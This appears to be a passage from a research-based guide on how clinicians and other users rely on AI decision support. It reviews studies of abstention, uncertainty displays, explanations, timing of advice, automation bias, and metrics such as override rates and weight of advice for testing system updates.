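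Every clinician first judged three cases without AI, then was randomly assigned to one of two groups for six more. One group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other, the researchers replaced every wrong prediction and a few correct ones with a message that the model deferred to the clinician. The table gives results for the predictions hidden from the second group, most of which were wrong.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
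|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated when the condition was absent | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Not treated when the condition was present | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Abstention removed the unnecessary treatments that wrong predictions had caused, but clinicians still left more patients untreated than they did without AI. They may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though each clinician in that group had confirmed that the AI might or might not have assessed the condition as present. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the displayed predictions could have drawn attention away from the missing ones.

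After an abstention, clinicians who had used decision support before left 2 percentage points more of the conditions untreated, compared with 13 points more for clinicians who had not. But the experienced group included more physicians and older people, and the study was too small to test the difference. Clinicians rated cases with abstentions as slightly harder (1.27 on a four-point scale) than cases without AI (1.17).

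The effect of abstention on workload depends on whether users checked the AI's advice before the change. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) argues that users have to verify every suggestion, so fewer, better suggestions save them time. That is plausible for a doctor who already reads every X-ray herself. But a doctor who used to accept most of the AI's readings has more work when it abstains, and the added cases are difficult. If several come at the end of a shift, she may not have enough time for them.

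What the screen shows when the AI abstains also affects how well people perform. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), which used wildlife photographs, people did better when the screen told them the AI had deferred, but worse when it also showed the AI's uncertain prediction. The researchers doubted that this result would hold for other tasks or for experts.

### When showing uncertainty improves decisions

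Researchers disagree about whether showing uncertainty improves decisions or just makes people trust AI less. The studies differ in how well the uncertainty scores identified errors, what users could do about a doubtful output, and how much users already relied on the AI.

Showing uncertainty is most likely to help if users accept too much wrong advice, the scores identify that advice, and users can find a better answer themselves. For example, a low score may help a radiologist who can inspect another view of the bone. A person who knows no more than the AI may trust it less but still give the wrong answer, as many of Steyvers's participants did.

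Even experts don't always act on a warning. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), experts looked at blood cell images alongside the AI's prediction and an uncertainty score. They agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Some of those predictions had low uncertainty scores, so the display gave the experts no reason to doubt them.

Lower trust does more harm if users already reject good advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists received correct advice 1,384 times after making a mistake, and changed to the right answer only 139 times. They received wrong advice 569 times after getting a case right, and gave up the right answer 82 times. A display that made them more cautious about the advice could prevent at most those 82 errors, and might also reduce the 139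 corrections. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), confidence scores that were too low likewise reduced the AI's benefit because people rejected more correct advice.

Such users might even do better with confidence scores that are too high. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, used data on how people respond to advice to choose which confidence to display. In four tasks with hundreds of participants, overstating the AI's confidence improved people's final predictions. Fregosi and colleagues worry that this approach is not transparent and could cause overreliance where people remain accountable for critical decisions. A display that exaggerates confidence to overcome users' caution would also mislead them once they became less cautious.

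Trust can rise when an AI shows its uncertainty. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed an AI's outlines of spinal tuberculosis on scans. With uncertainty information, their average trust score rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and their review time fell from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds. These changes are an improvement only if the physicians still caught the AI's mistakes, which neither figure measures.

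*As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also found in a randomised experiment that people's confidence in their own decisions moved towards the AI's confidence. Suppose a doctor is right about 60% of the time on a type of X-ray but feels 70% sure. If the AI shows 90%, she may feel 80% sure and become less likely to ask a colleague. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) found that people did better in a card game with 703 participants when researchers adjusted the AI's confidence scores to account for players' confidence in their own predictions. A score that is well calibrated for the AI alone may therefore not be the most useful to the person reading it.

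### Checks before testing a new display with people

When the display of uncertainty changes, the developer should add these checks to the comparison of old and new outputs:

- Compare calibration and discrimination for both versions, in each confidence band and for each important condition. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites evidence that a small overall calibration error can hide large errors for rare conditions, which makes abstention harmful for those patients. For example, an AI that marks 1,000 readings 90% could be right on 874 of 950 common fractures but only 26 of 50 rare ones. Its overall accuracy would be exactly 90%, but it would be right on only 52% of the rare fractures.
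- Use interviews and past override records to find the cut-offs that users apply, such as 80% or 90%, and count the right and wrong outputs that cross them.
- Check that each number still means the same thing. Risk must not have become confidence, and a 95% interval must not have become an 80% one without a clear label.
- Measure how often intervals contain the true value and how often lists contain the right answer. OmniMed-Jev also warns that the guarantees of conformal prediction are weaker when patients differ from those the developer used to set it up.
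- Compare the hedging in old and new text on the same questions, and repeat some questions in different tones. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* cites a study in which language models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was severe or the user sounded anxious.
- Count the abstentions per shift and the conditions they affect, and estimate how long users will need for these cases.

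The developer should also record exactly how the screen shows uncertainty, as the DECIDE-AI reporting guidelines for clinical studies require. The user test should include correct outputs whose confidence fell and wrong outputs whose confidence rose, because both rejecting good advice and accepting bad advice can harm users.

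## Changes to explanations, wording and timing of advice

An update can change how users act on an AI system's conclusion and score without changing either. For example, a fracture detector might display "Fracture, 82%" after the doctor has recorded her own reading. An updated version might add a one-sentence explanation, colour the part of the bone that most influenced the result, show "Refer to orthopaedics" instead of the score, or display the result as soon as she opens the X-ray.

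Developers often add explanations hoping that users will catch more of the AI's errors. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, considers such benefits plausible but says the evidence for them is scarce.

### Explanations that make checking easier

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit. If checking is too much work, they accept the advice. On this account, an explanation reduces wrong acceptances only if it makes checking much easier. Sánchez suggests, on a similar basis, that AI helps most when users can check its output quickly.

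The researchers tested the theory with mazes. Online participants had to work out which of four exits was the real one, and an AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. Half of the 340 participants in the first study also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

The highlighted path made no clear difference on small and medium mazes, which people could solve fairly easily themselves. On the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the highlighted path accepted fewer wrong suggestions.

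In the second study, participants got written directions for the same path ("left, up, right" and so on). They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as many as people who had no explanation. In a third study, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, but only 15 people used this version, and each saw about three wrong suggestions.

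An update that turns a picture into text could therefore lead people to accept more wrong answers, even if the explanation contains the same information. However, mazes are an unusually favourable case for explanations, because a path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the answer is right. Few explanations in medicine can prove a diagnosis.

### Explanations that persuade

An explanation can also make people more willing to accept advice whether or not the advice is right. Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020). Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Each condition had about 100 participants, and the AI was roughly as accurate as they were.

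Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and confidence score, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the most influential words. For logic questions, it was an argument of one or two sentences that one of the researchers had prepared.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score were right 89% of the time, compared with 88% for those who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer. That difference was not significant, and the other tasks gave the same result.

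The averages hid opposite effects on the beer reviews and logic questions, where the explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, the explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. The researchers suggest that most of the AI's mistakes there were obvious to people, who learned to rely on it less.

In comments after the task, 29 participants said they had used the explanations to skim the text, and 17 said they had used them to check the AI's reasoning. Readers who skim may miss a complaint at the end of a review if the AI highlights only the praise at the start.

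The researchers also tried showing the best argument for a second answer when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed less often with doubtful advice, but they still had to find the right answer themselves, and their final answers did not become significantly more accurate.

Whether persuasion does more harm than good depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose doctors decide only whether a bone is broken, so rejecting a right reading always produces an error. An explanation raises their acceptance of right readings from 85% to 92%, and of wrong readings from 50% to 65%. Then:

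change in the team's error rate = (1 − AI accuracy) × 15 points − AI accuracy × 7 points

If the AI is right 90% of the time, the doctors make 48 fewer errors per 1,000 X-rays. If it is right 60% of the time, they make 18 more. The break-even point is about 68% accuracy. The same explanation could therefore reduce the doctors' errors overall but increase them on wrist X-rays, if an update has introduced new AI errors there.

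Hildt describes an AI that listened to emergency calls in Copenhagen and recognised cardiac arrests faster than the dispatchers and with higher sensitivity. Its alerts gave no reasons. In a randomised trial, dispatchers who received the alerts did not identify significantly more cardiac arrests than those who worked without them. Some researchers think explanations would have made dispatchers more willing to act on the alerts, but nobody has studied why they didn't act on them. False alerts may also have discouraged them.

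### Highlighted regions on medical images

Medical image software often explains a result with a heatmap, which colours the regions that most influenced the model. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heatmaps help clinicians recognise a bad model. In the trial, 457 clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause of patients' acute respiratory failure. The group's later study of abstention used the same kind of patient.

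Each clinician first saw two cases without AI, then six with AI predictions. A standard model made the predictions for three of the six, and a model the researchers had deliberately biased made them for the other three. For example, one biased model gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. The researchers randomly assigned about half the clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions. The table gives the change in diagnostic accuracy from a baseline of 73.0%, in percentage points.

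| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Heatmaps recovered about 2.3 points of the loss from biased predictions, but the improvement was not significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points). A moderate benefit is possible, though even 7.2 points would be less than two-thirds of the loss.

These heatmaps should have been easy to check. In an example from the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the colours covered bones outside the lungs, because the model was using bone density to estimate age. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. Making an explanation easy to check is evidently not enough if users don't look at it or don't understand what the colours mean. The maze participants, by contrast, had practised with the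 AI and found out immediately when it was wrong.

A heatmap is also weaker evidence that an answer is correct than a path drawn through a maze. If the heatmap covers a bone in a pneumonia case, the model's reasoning is suspect, but a heatmap over the lungs does not show that the patient has pneumonia.

Two other studies of specialists found little benefit from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% alone to 87.7% with AI predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the AI. The last increase was not significant. Romeo and Conti summarise a study of 92 radiologists by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, in which heatmaps helped radiologists read mammograms only when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong,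 the heatmaps tended to encourage overdiagnosis, probably because radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest.

An update can change which parts of an image are highlighted to explain a diagnosis, even if the diagnosis stays the same. Many explanation tools use a second, simpler model to approximate the original, so their output may not accurately show how the original works. Hildt describes a study that applied one such tool to three models for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. All three were more than 82% accurate, but the tool highlighted partly different brain regions for each. A developer that replaces one model with another should therefore compare the highlighted regions as well as the diagnoses. If the highlighting moves from a fracture to the edge of the image, a doctor may reject a reading that she would have accepted before.

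Testers can find out whether users pay attention to explanations by giving them some that make no sense. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test in which clinicians chose insulin doses alone, then with the AI's suggested dose, and then with the dose and an explanation. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the explanation without telling the clinicians, so that it linked patient characteristics to the wrong contributions. If clinicians accept a dose as readily with a shuffled explanation as with a real one, they are probably not reading the explanations.

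### Reviews from 2025 and 2026

Romeo and Conti examined whether explanations reduce automation bias as part of their 2025 review in *AI & Society*. They reviewed 35 studies published between January 2015 and April 2025, with 19,774 participants in total. Eleven of the studies were about healthcare, and others covered defence, finance, recruitment and public administration.

Some researchers conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but often fail to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. Changing the type of explanation has not solved the problem. Naiseh and colleagues tried four types with 41 participants screening chemotherapy prescriptions, and none made them significantly better at detecting wrong recommendations. In a personnel selection task, complex explanations increased mental workload. Very simple explanations were especially misleading in a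 study of 220 psychiatrists choosing antidepressants.

The 2025 studies in the review had mixed results. Romeo and Conti cite an experiment by Gegoff and colleagues as evidence that informative explanations can reduce overreliance. In that experiment, 142 people managed simulated uncrewed vehicles. In a similar task with 160 students, Tatasciore and Loft found that feedback meant to correct people's trust did not help them recognise wrong advice. Romeo and Conti recommend designs that encourage users to check the evidence themselves.

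The review has several weaknesses. One study, in which people classified aircraft, supplied 9,000 of the participants. Romeo and Conti excluded conference papers and preprints, and they acknowledge that their search missed several relevant studies. Neither *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* nor Jabbour's trial is among the 35 studies it covers. The studies also measured automation bias in different ways, and the review does not combine them into one estimate. The review gives developers good reason to doubt that an explanation will prevent errors, but they cannot use it to estimate how many errors to expect.

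*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a review of generative AI in medical education, similarly reports that visual and written explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

### Recommendations and fluent summaries

A risk score leaves the user to decide what to do, but a recommendation such as "Order a CT scan" contains the developer's decision about how much risk justifies a scan. If the recommendation replaces the score, a doctor can no longer tell whether the patient's risk is 20% or 95%. If a later update lowers the cut-off from 20% to 10%, she will see the same words for patients whose risk is between 10% and 20% too.

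Combining several scores into one can also lead people to check an AI's advice less. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Kupfer and colleagues in which 93 people chose job candidates with an AI dashboard. Some saw one overall matching score, and others saw separate scores for education, skills and personality. Those with the single score checked the AI's recommendations less thoroughly, although their decisions were not significantly worse.

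Language models can replace a score with a paragraph that sounds like a colleague's opinion. Liu and colleagues warn that these models sometimes produce false medical statements in fluent prose and tend to settle on a diagnosis too early in complex cases. Longer text may be more convincing, since Romeo and Conti cite research in which people found longer explanations more plausible.

The logic questions in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* give some idea of how readers might respond. Each answer, right or wrong, had a written argument for it, just as a language model can argue for almost any conclusion. Only 2% of participants reported using these arguments to check the AI, compared with 17% for the highlighted reviews. The researchers suggest that the arguments took more effort to check. But people wrote the arguments, and the participants were not experts, so doctors might respond differently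 to a language model's summary of a patient they know.

The maze results suggest a possible remedy. If each statement in a summary links to the laboratory result or image region behind it, a doctor can check it in seconds, much as she could follow a highlighted path through a maze. The links would not help her notice omissions. If the summary leaves out an abnormal potassium result, she will find it only by reading the full record.

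### Advice before or after the user's own judgement

People who see the AI's advice first may never form an independent opinion. In two experiments, Agudo and colleagues asked 80 and 160 participants to assess a defendant's guilt. According to Romeo and Conti, those who saw the AI's assessment before making their own were significantly more likely to agree with it when it was wrong.

Having doctors judge before they see the AI's advice has disadvantages too. Cabitza and colleagues compared both orders with 12 radiologists and 44 cardiologists. Showing the AI's advice first improved diagnostic accuracy, although wrong advice also had more influence. When doctors judged first, some kept their original opinion despite the AI's advice, and others came to trust the AI too much. Agreement with the AI may reassure a doctor even when both have made the same mistake.

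Time pressure makes the order matter more. In an experiment with 40 people, Cao and colleagues found that participants followed the AI more closely when they had less time for the final decision. Having more time with the case before seeing the advice encouraged them to trust their own judgement.

An update can accidentally change whether users see the AI's advice before or after forming their own opinion. Suppose a fracture detector takes two minutes to analyse an X-ray, and doctors usually form an opinion while they wait. If a new version takes two seconds, the result appears before they have looked at the X-ray. The developer would probably describe the update only as a speed improvement.

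Some designs deliberately make users think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three of them in an online experiment, with 199 participants in the final analysis. Participants looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and picked a replacement. The AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The three designs were:

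- Answer first: participants made their own choice, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
- Delay: the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.
- On request: participants had to click a button to see the suggestion.

The comparison group saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, in some cases with a confidence score. The table combines the three designs because their results did not differ significantly. The accuracy figures are for choosing which ingredient to remove.

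| | No AI | Advice at once | Designs that prompt thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |
| Trust in the AI's suggestions (1 to 5) | | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Would like to use the system frequently (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

The designs reduced wrong acceptances by a quarter, but participants still did much worse than people without AI on the questions the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Judging from the figures, participants were right slightly less often when the AI was right, perhaps 67% of the time instead of 72%, though this could be chance. For the complete decision, including the replacement, wrong acceptances fell from 30% to 26%, which was not a significant change.

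Users' approval fell only slightly. Romeo and Conti write that participants trusted and preferred the simpler designs, but neither difference in the table is statistically significant. Participants did find the simpler designs less complex. Romeo and Conti also report that people who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more from the designs that prompt thinking, so some users can gain little even when the average improves.

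The effect on decision time depends on the design and on how people worked before. Delaying the advice by 30 seconds for each X-ray would add 50 minutes to a day with 100 X-rays, unless doctors used the time to examine the images. An answer-first design, in which doctors give their own answer before seeing the AI's, adds little time for a doctor who already reads every X-ray herself, but it adds the time of a full reading for one who has been relying on the AI. Showing advice only on request adds no waiting time for doctors who never ask for it, but they also lose its benefit.

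A stricter design requires users to justify their decision in writing. Liu and colleagues describe DEFT-AI, a related approach in medical training in which trainees have to state their own diagnostic reasoning before they see the AI's recommendation. The order matters because a doctor who writes her reasons afterwards can copy the AI's. Kupfer and colleagues found that telling participants that the AI could make errors significantly increased checking, but emphasising their responsibility did not.

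### One finding in three wordings

Suppose a fracture detector finds a possible break in the scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist, and gives it a probability of 70%. If the score is well calibrated, about 70 of every 100 such patients have the fracture and 30 do not. Three versions of the software could present the same finding as follows:

- Score: "Scaphoid fracture: 70%."
- Recommendation: "Apply a cast and repeat the X-ray in two weeks."
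- Summary: "A faint line crosses the middle of the scaphoid, which fits the patient's fall and the pain near the thumb. No other injury is visible."

| Wording | Behaviour at risk | Cases that would reveal the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Doctors apply their own cut-offs. One who acts only above 80% would send all 100 patients home, including the 70 with a fracture. Others may take longer because they have to work out what to do next. | Real fractures with scores just below common cut-offs |
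| Recommendation | Doctors apply the cast without examining the wrist, so up to 30 patients without a fracture get one. They can't see that the AI was only 70% sure. | False findings that a short examination would correct |
| Summary | Doctors accept the finding because the story fits, and stop looking for other injuries. Those who check every statement take longer. | A correct scaphoid finding with a second fracture that the AI missed, and summaries with one false detail |

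The last sentence of the summary could do the most harm, because a doctor who reads that the other bones are intact has less reason to check them than one who sees only the score or the recommendation. If the software withholds the summary until the doctor has recorded her own reading, she will at least have searched the whole image before she sees that sentence.

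## Measuring overrides, automation bias, decision time, workload and trust

Many systems log overrides automatically, so the override rate is often the first figure a hospital checks after an update. It counts both rejections of wrong outputs, which are the reason for having a person in charge, and rejections of right ones. In the invented example below, users see 1,000 outputs from each version of a system. The last column shows what would have happened if they had responded to version 2's outputs as they did to version 1's.

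| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 2 with unchanged behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs | 800 | 900 | 900 |
| Right outputs overridden | 80 (10%) | 90 (10%) | 90 (10%) |
| Wrong outputs | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong outputs overridden | 120 (60%) | 40 (40%) | 60 (60%) |
| All overrides | 200 (20%) | 130 (13%) | 150 (15%) |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 80 | 60 | 40 |

After the update, users override fewer outputs and accept fewer wrong ones (60, down from 80). They accept fewer only because the AI makes half as many errors (100, down from 200). Users now catch 40% of the errors, down from 60%. If they still caught 60%, they would accept only 40 wrong outputs.

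The override rate would have fallen to 15% anyway, because there were fewer errors to reject. The problem appears in the log only as the gap between 15% and 13%, and calculating the 15% requires knowing which outputs were wrong. A 13% rate is also compatible with excellent checking, since users who rejected 95 wrong outputs and 35 right ones would produce it while accepting only five errors. Tracking overrides after release therefore can't replace testing users on cases with known answers.

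### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

With known answers, a tester can calculate two rates:

acceptance of wrong advice = wrong outputs accepted / all wrong outputs

rejection of right advice = right outputs rejected / all right outputs

In the example, acceptance of wrong advice rises from 40% to 60%, while rejection of right advice stays at 10%. Researchers often call the first over-reliance and the second under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found little agreement on measures. Some definitions of over-reliance count every wrong output that a user accepts, while others count only cases in which the user first had a different answer. A developer who compares its results with a published figure should check that figure's denominator.

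A single rate that combines following right advice with rejecting wrong advice can hide a failure to catch errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised this combined rate by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet people overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The higher combined rate was therefore not evidence that explanations helped people spot errors.

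Averages across users can mislead too. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. A test that recruited only senior staff could therefore make an update look safer than it would be for their junior colleagues. The difference in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions overstates the harm from the wrong ones, because it includes any help from the right ones.

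*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes how often people follow an AI from how well they choose when to follow it. Version 2's users overrode 130 outputs, enough to reject all 100 wrong ones, but most of the outputs they rejected were right. A general warning to trust the AI less would probably do little for them, because they need help recognising errors.

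Nobody can recognise every error, so Guo and colleagues compare users with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the same information. They also measure mistakes by how much they worsen the outcome, so wrongly following the AI counts for less when the user's own answer was just as likely to be wrong.

### Omission errors

The override rate leaves out omission errors, so testers have to measure them separately:

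omission error rate = problems missed while the system was silent / all problems on which the system was silent

People also miss problems when they work without a system. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, allowed for this by including cases without alerts. They asked 120 medical students to prescribe medicines for nine invented patients, each of whom had one harmful prescription on their list. In some cases the software flagged the harmful prescription, and in others it missed it and raised a false alert about a safe medicine.

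| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students missed the harmful prescription | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Students withheld the safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Students missed almost half of the harmful prescriptions without any alerts (first column), so the incorrect alerts added about 29 points to reach 77.8%. Without that baseline, a tester might attribute the whole 77.8% to automation bias. Even the 29 points may not all come from the software's failure to flag the real problem, because the false alert could have distracted students from it, as wrong marks may have distracted Huegli's airport screeners.

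The second row measures commission errors, which the incorrect alerts increased by about 57 points. The researchers had told students that alerts were occasionally wrong and to always check the drug reference, which students could open from the alert.

To see what an update has changed, the developer needs to compare it with the old version. A group working without AI can show how many problems users would miss anyway.

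### First and final answers

When a doctor accepts an AI's wrong reading of "no fracture", the AI's advice may have changed her mind, or she may have missed the fracture herself. The tester can find out by asking her to record an answer before and after she sees the advice. If her first answer differs from the AI's and one of the two answers is right, there are four possible results.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Result |
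|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Helpful change |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Missed correction |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Error resisted |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Harmful change |

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) turns these results into two rates:

right advice taken = helpful changes / (helpful changes + missed corrections)

wrong advice resisted = errors resisted / (errors resisted + harmful changes)

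For example, the dermatologists who rarely changed their diagnoses followed correct advice in 10% of the cases where they needed it and resisted wrong advice 86% of the time.

A simpler measure, the switch fraction, is the share of initial disagreements in which the user switches to the AI's answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports it alongside the two rates above. On its own, it shows only how much the AI influences users, because an update that doubled both helpful and harmful switches would double the switch fraction.

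Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, recorded first and final answers from 50 American physicians. Each physician watched a video of an actor with chest pain and answered four multiple-choice questions about triage, risk and treatment, and could change each answer after getting advice from GPT-4. Everyone saw the same prepared advice on the first two questions and could query GPT-4 freely on the other two. This trial is separate from the one with written cases that Sánchez reviews.

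The patient was a white man for half of the physicians and a Black woman for the rest. The average score rose from 47% to 65% in the first group and from 63% to 80% in the second. Physicians were willing to change their minds, but these are net gains, so a physician who corrected one answer and changed another from right to wrong would have the same score as before.

No group answered twice without GPT-4, so some physicians might have improved just by thinking again. GPT-4 also received a written description of the patient's heart tracing, which mentioned a subtle sign that physicians could have missed in the image. Goh and colleagues doubt that this explains the gain, because the sign would not have changed the patient's risk category.

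The triage question also shows how these measures could fail to detect an update. The prepared advice correctly recommended giving aspirin and sending the patient to the emergency department. At first, 12% of physicians chose this, while 62% chose a stress test to be done within two or three days. When the researchers repeated the question on the version of ChatGPT available in May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test.

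With that advice, most physicians would have seen the AI agree with their mistake. Neither of the two rates would count such cases, because there would be no disagreement to resolve. The rate of accepting wrong advice would count them, so testers need it even if they record first answers.

### Changes in confidence

Advice can make users more certain without changing their answers. Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues measured this with ten Romanian radiology residents in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026). The residents rated 223 breasts on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for mammograms, and rated their confidence, both from 1 to 5. Four weeks later they saw the same images with an AI's output and their first answers, and could revise both their BI-RADS and confidence ratings.

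| | Readings out of 2,230 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rating changed | 216 | 9.7% |
| Confidence changed | 429 | 19.2% |
| Confidence changed but rating did not | 325 | 14.6% |
| Rating, confidence or both changed | 541 | 24.3% |

Recording only the ratings would have missed 60% of the readings that changed. Confidence rose in 372 readings and fell in 57. The share of readings with a confidence of 4 or 5 rose from 70.0% to 81.3%, but exact agreement with two experts' joint ratings rose only from 46.6% to 47.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

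The residents also gave a reason for each change. They said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked in 36.6% of rating changes, but in only 5.5% of cases where they changed just their confidence. In 83.4% of these confidence-only changes, they said they trusted the AI over their own first judgement, which suggests that they were often reassured without finding anything new in the image.

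Of the changed ratings, 60.6% moved closer to the experts' rating and 37.0% moved further away. Individual residents reacted very differently, which an average would hide. One raised 16 ratings and lowered two, while another raised seven and lowered 23.

Cîrlig and colleagues had no group that reread the images without AI, so seeing the images a second time may account for some of the added confidence. They also didn't include deliberately wrong advice, so they couldn't measure automation bias directly. A test of an update could include both, and report confidence separately for right and wrong final answers.

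### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, users can move part of the way towards the AI's advice. The weight of advice measures how far they go:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a bed manager expects a patient to stay four days, the AI predicts eight, and she settles on five. She has moved one day out of a possible four, so the weight of advice is 0.25. A value of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she adopted it completely.

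The formula is undefined when the first answer equals the advice, and *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) warns that it is unstable when the two are close. If the manager first says 7.9 days, sees a prediction of 8 and settles on 7.5, the result is −4. One such case among ten would lower the average to 0.05 if the other nine were 0.5. *GPT has become financially literate* (2023) describes a common remedy, which is to limit values to the range from 0 to 1. Reporting the median also helps.

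Some researchers ignore the direction of the change. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) divides the size of the user's change by the size of the gap between the user's first estimate and the prediction. A manager who went from four days to three after seeing a prediction of eight would score 0.25, the same as a manager who went from four to five. If the sign were kept, the first manager would score −0.25.

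Moving towards an AI's advice is an improvement only if the advice is better than the user's first answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that the switch fraction and the weight of advice describe how people rely on an AI, but not whether they should. To account for this, testers can calculate the weight of advice separately for predictions that were closer to the truth than the user's first answer and for those that were further from it.

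### How recording a first answer disturbs normal use

Asking people to answer before they saw the AI's advice was one of the designs that reduced acceptance of wrong advice in Buçinca's experiment with meals. A test that requires a first answer may therefore underestimate how much wrong advice people accept from a product that normally shows its advice with the case. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked for an answer before showing the advice, so much of the published evidence has this limitation.

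*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* reports experiments in which online participants predicted apartment prices with help from a model. Some participants could see how the model calculated its prices. One apartment had three bathrooms but only one bedroom, and the model greatly overpriced it. In the first two experiments, participants who saw the calculation corrected less of this error than those who did not.

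In the third experiment, participants priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. The fourth experiment did not ask for first prices, and the difference returned except when a message pointed out the unusual layout. The researchers suspect that participants' first prices in the third experiment anchored their final ones. A developer testing an update that shows more of the model's workings could therefore miss a real danger by asking users to answer before they see the model's output.

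The AI may also influence the first answers people give, before they see its output. In a pilot for the third experiment, participants worked through apartments one at a time, pricing each one, seeing the model's price and then revising their own. Those with the simplest visible model soon gave first answers closer to its predictions, probably because they had learned how it worked. The researchers solved this by collecting all the first answers before introducing the model. That won't work for doctors who have used the old version for a year, because it may already have influenced how they judge cases on their own.

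Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, found that requiring a provisional decision first did not make a radiology task take longer.

A reasonable compromise is to record some participants' answers before they see the AI's advice and let the rest work as they normally would. The first group shows how the advice changes people's answers, and the second gives a more realistic estimate of how many of the AI's errors people accept.

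### Decision time

Decision times are usually skewed, because most cases are quick and a few take much longer. Suppose a doctor reads 100 X-rays, 90 of them in 30 seconds each and ten difficult ones in five minutes each. The mean is 57 seconds, although no reading took close to 57 seconds. The median, the middle value when the times are in order, is 30 seconds and describes a typical reading much better.

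The median can also hide a serious delay. If an update doubled the time for the ten difficult X-rays, the median would still be 30 seconds, but the doctor would need another 50 minutes. Testers should therefore also report the total time and the 95th percentile, the time within which users finish 95% of cases. In this example, the 95th percentile would rise from five minutes to ten.

Alerts that nobody answers have no decision time, so they need separate treatment. If the tester leaves them out, a version that nurses ignore more often could appear to get faster responses.

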